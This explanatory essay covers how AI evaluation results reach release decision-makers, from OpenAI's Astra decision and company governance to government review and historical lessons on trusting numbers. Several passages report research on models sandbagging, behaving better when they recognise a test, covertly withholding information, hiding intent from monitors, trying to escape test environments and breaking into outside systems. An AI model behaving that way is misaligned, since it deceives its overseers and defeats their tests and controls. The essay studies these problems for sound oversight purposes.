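# Communicating quantitative evaluation results to non-technical decision-makers

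## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and what test results reach them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before they release it. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in protected software. Others measure what it tends to do when it works alone, or how well filters and monitoring stop people from misusing it. Researchers call these structured tests evaluations. The results go to whoever makes the release decision, which is whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw the model. The decision-maker is usually a chief executive, but sometimes a board committee or, since the summer of 2026, a government official. Few decision-makers are statisticians or machine-learning researchers. Communicating evaluation results means giving them an accurate and usable account of what the tests found, including how much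 the tests left uncertain.

In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced a decision about releasing a model named Astra. After internal evaluations, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the higher of two capability thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy, which are levels of ability that require stated precautions. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. It had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. A security breach also contributed to the slowdown. In July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face,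 a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to hardening its training systems afterwards. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI chose to release it with stronger safeguards against misuse and failure.

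OpenAI has treated "cannot rule out" as a finding, though to an outsider it probably sounds like the absence of one. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote with regulators in mind as a companion to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), states that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that they had crossed it. At the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet that standard. Executives given the same result would therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on whether they heard "we found nothing definite" or "we must act as if it is there."

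### The evaluations

Many of the numbers that reach a decision-maker come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model, so it is inexpensive to run and its results are easy to compare across models. In biology, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. The company decides beforehand what score will make it suspect that a model has crossed a threshold, and calls that score an indicative threshold. The questions are a proxy for the real activity, and a model that answers them well may still be unable to enable an attack. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some of these evaluations can help to rule out a capability, but that a pass does not establish that the model has it.

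Expert red-teaming is less structured. Specialists in fields such as computer intrusion or virology use the model as an attacker would and follow up whatever looks promising. They mostly describe what they got the model to do, how long it took and where it failed, rather than give a score. OpenAI classes this work among its "deep dives", the slower investigations that its internal advisers can request when benchmark results leave them unsure. Red-teaming can find things that nobody thought to put in a question set. But the results depend heavily on who the experts were and how many days they had, so "the red team found nothing" means little unless the reader knows both.

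A human uplift trial comes closest to answering the question most decision-makers have, which is whether the model makes people more dangerous. The organizers split participants into two groups, give one the model and the other only a baseline such as a search engine, and set both the same task. Uplift is the difference in how well they do. OpenAI uses this idea to define its lower biological threshold, called High, as meaningful help for people with basic technical training to create known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. The year matters because a new model might add almost nothing to what a novice could do with last year's model but a lot to what a novice could do in 2021, so "little uplift" would be true only of the first comparison. These trials need human participants, time and, in biology, sometimes a working laboratory, so a company is unlikely to run one for every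 model.

Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold. OpenAI used to rerun its capability evaluations on the protected version of a model and look for lower scores. It now calls that approach flawed, presumably because a model that refuses a list of test questions may still answer them when an attacker rephrases them. The company now proposes measures closer to those a security department would use: how much effort a red-teamer needs to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals), what share of harmful requests the monitors catch, how quickly engineers close a known gap, and how many new accounts a banned user can open without detection. In its safety overview of the released model, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to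 break it. That may well be right, but a comparison with the previous model does not by itself show whether the remaining rate of successful attacks is low enough for a model that is also much better at hacking.

Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, an effort known as elicitation. OpenAI runs its capability evaluations on a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats any single result as a lower bound, because outsiders may find better techniques after release. It is also studying the possibility of "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use, and uses a cautious upper estimate to allow for it. When analysts report a score of 60%, they mean that the model can do at least that well, but a lay reader will naturally take the score as the model's full ability.

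Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has put more weight on what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post of 18 November 2026, describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to escape their own test environment and reach the live internet. It also describes checks on "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot bad behavior from a model's written reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat scores better on monitorability than one that cheats silently. This score is harder to explain to a board than a hacking score because it measures the company's ability to watch the model, and only indirectly the model itself.

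### The documents that carry results upward

OpenAI presents the results internally in two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the benchmark results and any observations that should change how people interpret them. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and the known limits of the information. OpenAI adopted the two reports partly by following the example of its competitor Anthropic.

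The public sees the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of testing, the capability results in each risk area and its reasoning for the release decision, but it may redact or summarize to protect safety or its intellectual property. Journalists, customers and most legislators therefore work from a shorter text than the chief executive does. Regulators get a different document, the Safety and Security Model Report. OpenAI writes one for each covered model under the governance framework it published in May to show how its practices meet the law in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update.

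These documents can use the same tests to assess different levels of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A model could therefore pose no severe risk under the first framework but a serious risk under the second, so someone who copies a sentence from one report to the other could mislead an official without writing anything false.

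System cards usually report one evaluation at a time and leave the reader to combine the results. Two other kinds of document are meant to combine them for the reader. A risk report, Anthropic's term, uses test results and safeguards to reach an overall judgment of how much risk the company is running. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's framework already contained the parts of a safety case in 2025. To show that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a model, the company can claim that the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, that monitors would catch offenders before the harm grew large, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each claim needs its own evidence. By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases by name. A safety case helps lay readers because they can see which conclusion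 is in doubt if, for example, the evidence for monitoring turns out to be weak.

### Who advises and who decides in the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the reports and makes a recommendation. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. Based on the safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose tighter conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and formally accepts any remaining risk.

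The group's independence has limits. Company leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles the group's position when necessary. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework explicitly states that the advisers cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand reports. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework, the board may also reverse a decision. These are real powers, but the board and its committee exercise them mostly using information from management.

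The directors also have a legal constraint. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be that directors must base safety and security decisions only on the company's mission (that AI should benefit all of humanity), not on commercial cost.

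OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The November post names the same advisory group and board committee but uses looser wording, under which the group "may" review the company's determinations. Who produces the assessments is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

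Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, governs releases through its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 versions gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, received the decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made risk reports a central part of it. Its most recent large decision was not based on a test score. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also moved early training of the next model from November to January, and described that delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular safety problem.

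Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows a Frontier Safety Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds needs a written safety case, and it can't be generally released until a corporate governance body judges that case adequate. This makes the written case more central to the decision than it was in OpenAI's 2025 procedure. It also makes it harder for an outsider to identify the individual responsible for the outcome.

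### Where governments come in

Until 2026 the United States government had no regular part in these decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The same month, before it had worked out how this would function, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold reported the request in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* on the word of a single unnamed source, but a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the account. According to The Information, Altman told staff in the memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied but told the government that it did not want the arrangement to last. On 8 July it announced that it would release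 the models to the public the next day, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reported.

The main evaluation result in that episode, as far as the public record shows, was a comparison. OpenAI and the administration both regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos, an Anthropic model that had already alarmed Washington. Anthropic had just withdrawn Mythos and its Fable model after an export control order. The comparison was probably easy for officials to repeat, because anyone who remembered the concern about Mythos could form an opinion of GPT-5.6 without asking which tests the two models were equal on. It was also unclear which part of the government was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

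The administration finalized a testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore could not know what standards the companies had to meet. Neither the administration nor the company has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process productive. The review applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to an Axios report cited in Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A model that anyone can download would not be reviewed, even though its developer cannot recall copies after release.

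A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when six companies signed a one-page accord with the president. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and outside scrutiny. Days later Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It answers to him and his chief of staff, and its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the chief technology officer of the Department of War and the head of the federal personnel office.

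This task force met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they committed to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The companies agreed to the December date, which people already call a deadline, and the White House announced no penalty for missing it.

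Congress may set firmer rules. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes. Following the November elections, Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A business group has urged Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but this is still only a proposal.

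Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It has staff who can run evaluations themselves, which most governments lack, but it only advises and cannot legally stop a release.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating model releases. The AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also gives more people inside the companies a reason to read test results. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited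 oversees OpenAI's systemic risks, so its directors now have a legal interest in understanding results that a team in another company produced.

### What these decision-makers have in common

None of these people has much time. The American review lasts at most 30 days, and OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a Critical designation in 25 days. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models more often than ever, and its framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. Waiting also costs money. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic less than two weeks after the company's first day of trading, which valued it at $2 trillion. By then, its valuation had dropped to about $1.3 trillion.

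Unlike most of the analysts, the decision-makers will also answer for the outcome. At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk in his own name. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported in October that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, had pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as a way to hold developers accountable. A person in that position will want to know what happens if the number is wrong, and may care about that more than about the number itself.

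A director cannot rerun a cyber evaluation to check the results, and an official outside the few specialist institutes usually has no one who can. Kupor wants the government to be able to verify what companies claim, and MeriTalk quotes him as saying officials would not just take the companies' word for it. He has suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. Until such auditors are in place, a director who doubts a figure in the Capabilities Report can do little except question the people who wrote it.

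## Why officials distrust numbers, and when they are right to

An official may distrust a test result for any of five reasons, which sound much the same in a meeting. The number may be more precise than the evidence allows. It may depend on an unstated value judgment. The people who produced it may gain from the answer. Earlier numbers of the same kind may have turned out wrong. Or the official may have no way to check it and expect to be blamed if it is wrong. Analysts often respond to all of these with more data, which helps with some of them. But repeating the test will not persuade an official who thinks it measured the wrong thing.

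Much of the history comes from two American disputes. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought in young civilian economists to compare weapons by their cost and what they would achieve in war, a method they called systems analysis. Several came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force had set up. Alain Enthoven, who ran the new Systems Analysis Office, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that officers had previously set military requirements without considering money, while the comptroller handled the money and stayed out of military questions.

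The other dispute was about nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to calculate how likely serious accidents at American commercial reactors were and how much harm they would do. The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. After the group published its criticisms in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary.

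### False precision

The reactor team traced the chains of component failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability of each failure and combined the results. Even inside the government, some people doubted that anyone could do this well yet. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Stephen Hanauer, who wondered whether they dared to start "till we really know how".

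The Lewis group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the team had greatly understated the error bounds around them, as the NRC acknowledged in January 1979. Lewis said the same on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He had no reason to think the team had misjudged the risk in either direction, but he was sure it had claimed to know the risk too exactly. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews from the electric utilities' research institute, concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. If that is right, an official who complained of false precision in 1975 was correct, but would have been wrong to conclude that reactors were more dangerous than the study claimed.

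The obvious remedy is to give a wider range and explain what it leaves out. Enthoven's office carried optimistic, pessimistic and most likely estimates through many of its calculations. But bounds are only as reliable as the judgment of the people who set them, and the reactor team had published bounds too.

Some agencies prefer to avoid numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. But vague words have also misled people. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff once put a plan's chance of success at about 30% and described it in writing as "a fair chance", which President Kennedy took to mean good odds.

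Enthoven had a more practical complaint about words. In a talk to naval officers, published by the U.S. Naval Institute as *Choosing Strategies and Selecting Weapon Systems* (1964), he considered the claim that nuclear power gives surface ships a "major increase" in effectiveness. Suppose a nuclear ship costs 33% more. The same budget then buys either three nuclear ships or four conventional ones, so the Secretary has to know whether "major" means more or less than 33%. If the Navy refuses to give a number, he still has to make the comparison by guessing.

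### Do numbers make officials overconfident?

The usual fear is that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and leads officials to take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials at two advanced military education programs, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel. It ran the same experiments on 3,017 members of the public, paid through an online marketplace.

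In the first experiment, participants read about fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each participant was randomly assigned to see every probability either in words, such as "likely", or as a percentage, such as 65%. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, the people who saw percentages should have been more willing to act, less willing to wait, or more swayed by both good and bad odds.

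Percentages did not make people more willing to act than words did. Among the public, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages. Among 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue, average support for acting was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. The evidence from the main group of 208 officials, who judged all three scenarios, is weaker. Their support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with percentages, which could easily be chance. Percentages may have made some officials more cautious, but Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether the caution came from thinking harder about the risk or from a dislike of acting on numbers.

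The experiment's design limits how far its results apply to AI. In the hostage scenario, both versions included a statement that the analysts considered their judgments subjective and their information incomplete. The experiment therefore tested numbers that came with a warning, which many benchmark scores lack. A benchmark score also isn't a probability of harm, although a hurried reader may take it for one. The participants' careers didn't depend on their answers, either. The results are decent evidence against removing numbers from a briefing, but weak evidence that a score is safe to present without a warning.

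The second experiment gives analysts more reason to worry. Participants estimated probabilities themselves, answering 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy grew in 2014, in either words or percentages. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), a measure called the Brier score. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no.

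Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words, because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the others. The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers converted words into numbers, and with one alternative conversion it fell to 6%. The gap also came mostly from the weakest participants. Among those who scored better than the median, officials who used words and those who used percentages did about equally well.

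In these experiments, the false confidence arose in the people who made the estimates rather than those who read them. It may be fairly easy to reduce. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied how 1,894 national security officials judge uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A company could give similarly brief training to staff who estimate the probability of serious misuse.

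### Hidden value judgments

During the Second World War, statisticians noticed that Atlantic convoys lost about the same number of ships whatever their size, so larger convoys would lose a smaller share. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963), the larger convoys then delivered less cargo in a given time because ships waited in port for the others, everyone sailed at the speed of the slowest, and the docks could not unload so many vessels at once. On this account, the statisticians made no arithmetical error, but they had counted surviving ships instead of measuring how much cargo arrived, which was what mattered to the war effort.

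The magazine, which belonged to the Air Force's supporters' association, saw the same problem in McNamara's preference for missiles over bombers. He compared them largely by how many targets they could destroy per dollar. The Air Force also wanted to search for mobile and unknown targets, which missiles can't do, so the choice of measure largely determined the choice of weapon.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, put the objection more crudely to Congress in 1966. He testified that cost-effectiveness experts would have advised the American colonists not to revolt, and that computer logic would have recommended coming to terms with Hitler in 1940 (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Great accomplishments do not the result from careful cost-effectiveness analysis*, 2022). This is unfair to Enthoven, who told the naval officers that analysis was only an aid to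 judgment. But Rickover was right that people sometimes fight for things the calculation leaves out.

More data cannot resolve an official's objection to what an evaluation counts. The analyst has to say which outcome the number measures, ask whether the official would choose the same one, and recalculate if not. Listing the assumptions at the back of the report is not enough, because the official cannot tell which of, say, 40 assumptions produced the answer.

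AI analysts make choices of this kind without noticing. An ordinary benchmark score is an average that counts every question equally. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumes a particular theory of capability. Under a different theory, standard in educational testing, two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates because they failed different questions. Neither theory is simply correct. If two models both score 60%, but one fails the easy steps of an attack and the other fails the step that stops most attackers, an official will want to know that before hearing the score.

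### Interested parties

Enthoven said the armed services routinely understated costs to get their weapons approved. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the mid-1980s, he described the practice as telling Congress that a weapon would cost a billion dollars when you knew it would cost ten. His office's own estimates for the B-70 bomber and the antimissile system were considerably higher than the services'. Contractors also understated costs. Lockheed bid far below its real costs for the C-5A transport plane because, he said, it expected to renegotiate later.

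But Enthoven's side also had interests. Meyers and Wong, in *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, admire McNamara's methods but accept that he used his new budgeting system to move power from the services to his own office. In 1963 the Air Force was preparing the cost-effectiveness figures on the Army's plan to acquire more aircraft. Everyone who produced figures had a stake in the results, so an official who rejected every interested source would have had no figures to use. Officials are right to check figures from an interested source, but the interest alone is a poor reason to assume that they are false.

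The check has to start from the raw data. Enthoven obtained security clearances so that his analysts could study the basic intelligence data. When they counted men, tanks and guns instead of divisions, they found NATO and the Soviet alliance roughly equal on the ground in Europe, though most people believed NATO was hopelessly outnumbered. An outside reviewer who sees only the developer's summary can't make such a check, and the developer's promise of good faith adds almost nothing.

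Findings deserve extra weight when they hurt the sponsor. In the late 1950s RAND, which depended on Air Force money, advised the Air Force not to oppose the Navy's Polaris submarine, on the grounds that it was a good weapon. Enthoven later recognized that RAND could be this frank partly because its advice was confidential. Staff at AI developers may likewise be blunter in an internal Capabilities Report than in a public system card, so an official who has read only the system card should ask for the internal report.

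### A record of error

Enthoven's staff once used accuracy figures from test ranges to urge one of the services to buy more accurate and more expensive weapons for its fighter-bombers. Officers replied that pilots aim worse when someone is shooting at them, which they called the "scare factor". They were right, and Enthoven revised the accuracy assumption. He also counted this as a success for his method, because a critic had been able to say exactly which assumption was wrong and how to fix it. He argued that critics can't do this when a recommendation rests on past experience alone.

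He had a point, but the correction came only after a quarrel that he admitted, in the U.S. Naval Institute text, had wasted time. Eventual correction is of little use to a minister who must decide by Friday. She can use a list of earlier estimates, including the bad ones, that shows what happened in each case and what analysts changed after each miss. Analysts who say only that this year's test is better are asking her to ignore the record. She may not forgive past errors easily, since psychologists have found that people often drop a formula after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

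The nuclear regulators handled their own error well in one respect. In the memorandum *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) told staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the reactor study, and to distribute the study from then on only with the review and the commission's statement attached. The NRC still uses the study's method, alongside engineering judgment, and credits the 1975 study with much of the numerical side of its regulation. AI developers could likewise attach corrections to old scores.

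### No way to check, and the blame

In McNamara's Pentagon, many experienced officers found that they could no longer argue with decisions in their own field. Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021) quotes the political scientist Robert Art, who wrote that McNamara had turned the expert career official into a "novice" and the inexperienced political appointee into a "professional". McNamara did this by demanding a kind of analysis that only he and his small staff could perform. Admiral George Anderson, newly retired, complained in 1963 that analysts who should have been advising the military now worked above it. The officers would still have to fight with whatever the analysts chose.

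Reviewers of the reactor study had a similar problem. The Lewis group found the text so unclear that outsiders struggled to follow its reasoning, which severely hampered peer review. The staff had also evaded some sound criticisms. The Executive Summary was easy to read, and much of it took the form of questions and answers for the public, including "Can a nuclear power plant explode like an atom bomb?", but it was the part that the NRC disowned. An official who cannot check the analysis gains little from plain language unless each sentence points to the evidence for it.

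Officials can also use numbers to protect themselves from blame. The historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," and argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt it mainly when their own judgment is under attack. A secure profession can ask people to trust its experience, as Victorian actuaries did when they told Parliament that no formula could replace their discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, faced opposition to its projects from railroads, utilities and rival agencies, and responded with ever stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits.

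His evidence consists of case histories, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, but McNamara fits the pattern well. He came from the Ford Motor Company and could not claim military judgment that generals would respect, but he could use numbers to justify overruling them. The generals' authority came from experience, so they had good reason to dislike the change.

If Porter is right, analysts should be as wary of an official who suddenly likes their number as of one who rejects it. After a public incident, a chief executive or minister may want a score below the threshold mainly so they can point to it later. It protects them better to have a dated record of what the analysts told them, what they asked, and why they decided as they did, along with a technical adviser who works for them and not the developer.

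### Where distrust of AI test results is justified

In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that software developers had screened for faults. On 23 February 2026 it published an audit and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, faulty tests rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, rated the set "Flawed".

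The 59.4% is easy to misquote because it is a share of only the problems that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points, because seeing a problem in training raises a model's score while a bad test that rejects a correct answer lowers it. OpenAI audited a second coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same year. Any score from either benchmark now needs a date and a note on whether it came before the audit.

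Epoch also had to correct its own work. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of very difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of them at research level. In June, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, so scores from before and after June come from different tests with the same name. With this many errors, a three-point gap between two models may mean nothing, although a 50-point gap almost certainly reflects a real difference. Developers have good reasons to keep many of their tests for dangerous capabilities private, but this means fewer people can notice mistakes in them.

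A benchmark with no faulty questions can still mislead. Jo and Wilson write a model's result on a question as the sum of several parts:

*result = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error*

Asking more questions shrinks the random error, but it may not reduce other errors, because benchmark authors usually write each question in only one way and models can be sensitive to phrasing. Error bars that reflect only the number of questions therefore have the same fault that Lewis found in the reactor study. They are too narrow because they leave out most sources of error.

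The most serious doubt is whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are presumably at least as good at this.

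Recognizing a test also changes what models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model behaved better when it believed it was being tested, so they could not rule out that this belief accounted for part of the improvement.

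An official who says "the model is only behaving because it knows you're watching" is raising a reasonable objection, and running the same test a thousand more times would not answer it. This doubt weakens good results much more than bad ones, because misbehavior is strong evidence of a problem even when the model suspects a test. Analysts can report how often the model mentioned being tested, what happened when they made the test more realistic, and what monitoring showed in actual use.

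### Finding out which objection it is

Officials rarely say exactly what they object to, and their first complaint is sometimes a polite substitute for another. "I'm not sure about the methodology" may well mean "I don't trust this company," so it is worth asking what concerns them before defending the number.

| What the official says | Probable objection | What to ask | What to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
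| "You can't possibly know it's 12%." | False precision | "Would you decide differently at 5% or at 30%?" | A range, and what it leaves out |
| "That isn't what worries me." | Hidden value judgment | "Which outcome would you count?" | The result recalculated on the official's measure |
| "Well, they would say that." | Interested party | "Whose check would you accept?" | A separate estimate from the raw data, and any findings that hurt the developer |
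| "We heard this last time." | Record of error | "Which figure let you down?" | Past estimates beside what happened, and what changed afterwards |
| "I'm the one who'll have to explain this." | Cannot check it and will be blamed | "Who will question you, and about what?" | A path from each claim to its evidence, an adviser of the official's own, and a dated record |

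## Agreeing beforehand whether the numbers advise or decide

Before testing starts, the decision-maker and the analysts need to agree whether the results will settle the decision or only inform it. A company can commit to delaying a release if the model scores above a certain level, or it can treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. Both can be sensible. But if they wait until the score arrives to choose, everyone will already know which answer suits them. A chief executive who wants to launch can call a bad score "just one input", and a safety team that wants to stop the launch can call the same score binding.

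### What the nuclear regulator chose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled this question for itself in its *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), twenty years after it disowned the Executive Summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The white paper calls a decision risk-based if officials rest it solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and risk-informed if they weigh those results together with other things, such as engineering judgment and operating experience.

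The commission declined to endorse risk-based decisions because reactor risk assessments were too uncertain to rely on that heavily, partly because nobody could be sure they were complete. Suppose analysts add up the chances of every accident they can think of and get 1 in 100,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. Under a risk-based rule, the plant passes. But the total leaves out accidents nobody thought of, and analysts can't tell from the calculation how likely those are.

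Under the older approach, which regulators call deterministic, officials chose a set of accidents and required safety systems that could cope with each one, without calculating how likely any of them was. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), commissioner Edward McGaffigan compared the two approaches. He thought the old rules were strong because they were cautious ("what if we are wrong") and weak because they could not show which parts of a plant mattered most to safety. When the numbers were too uncertain to settle a question, he wanted officials to rely on defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. The commission did not adopt all his wording, but it kept defense in depth as a basic principle.

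It also made an exception that lets a plant owner still use probability calculations to show that it meets a specific numerical limit, such as a limit on radiation dose. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, voted to delete the exception, but it stayed in. AI companies could make the same exception. A company might require its monitors to catch 99% of test attacks and treat that as pass or fail, without letting the result settle whether to release the model.

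A risk-informed decision can still involve firm numbers. In its guide to changing a nuclear plant's license, the NRC uses risk results to help justify a decision and allows other approaches. But it also sets limits that everyone knows before the owner applies. The NRC does not normally consider a change that would raise the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor fuel overheats, by more than 1 in 100,000. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner has to show that the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is under 1 in 10,000.

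The commission's reason for caution applies more strongly to AI. Reactor analysts have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, while each new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. But the commission is independent of the plant owners. AI companies mostly judge their own models, so any discretion they allow goes to people who gain from a release.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

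A company could set its own limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, the British nuclear regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, leaving the wide range in between to judgment.

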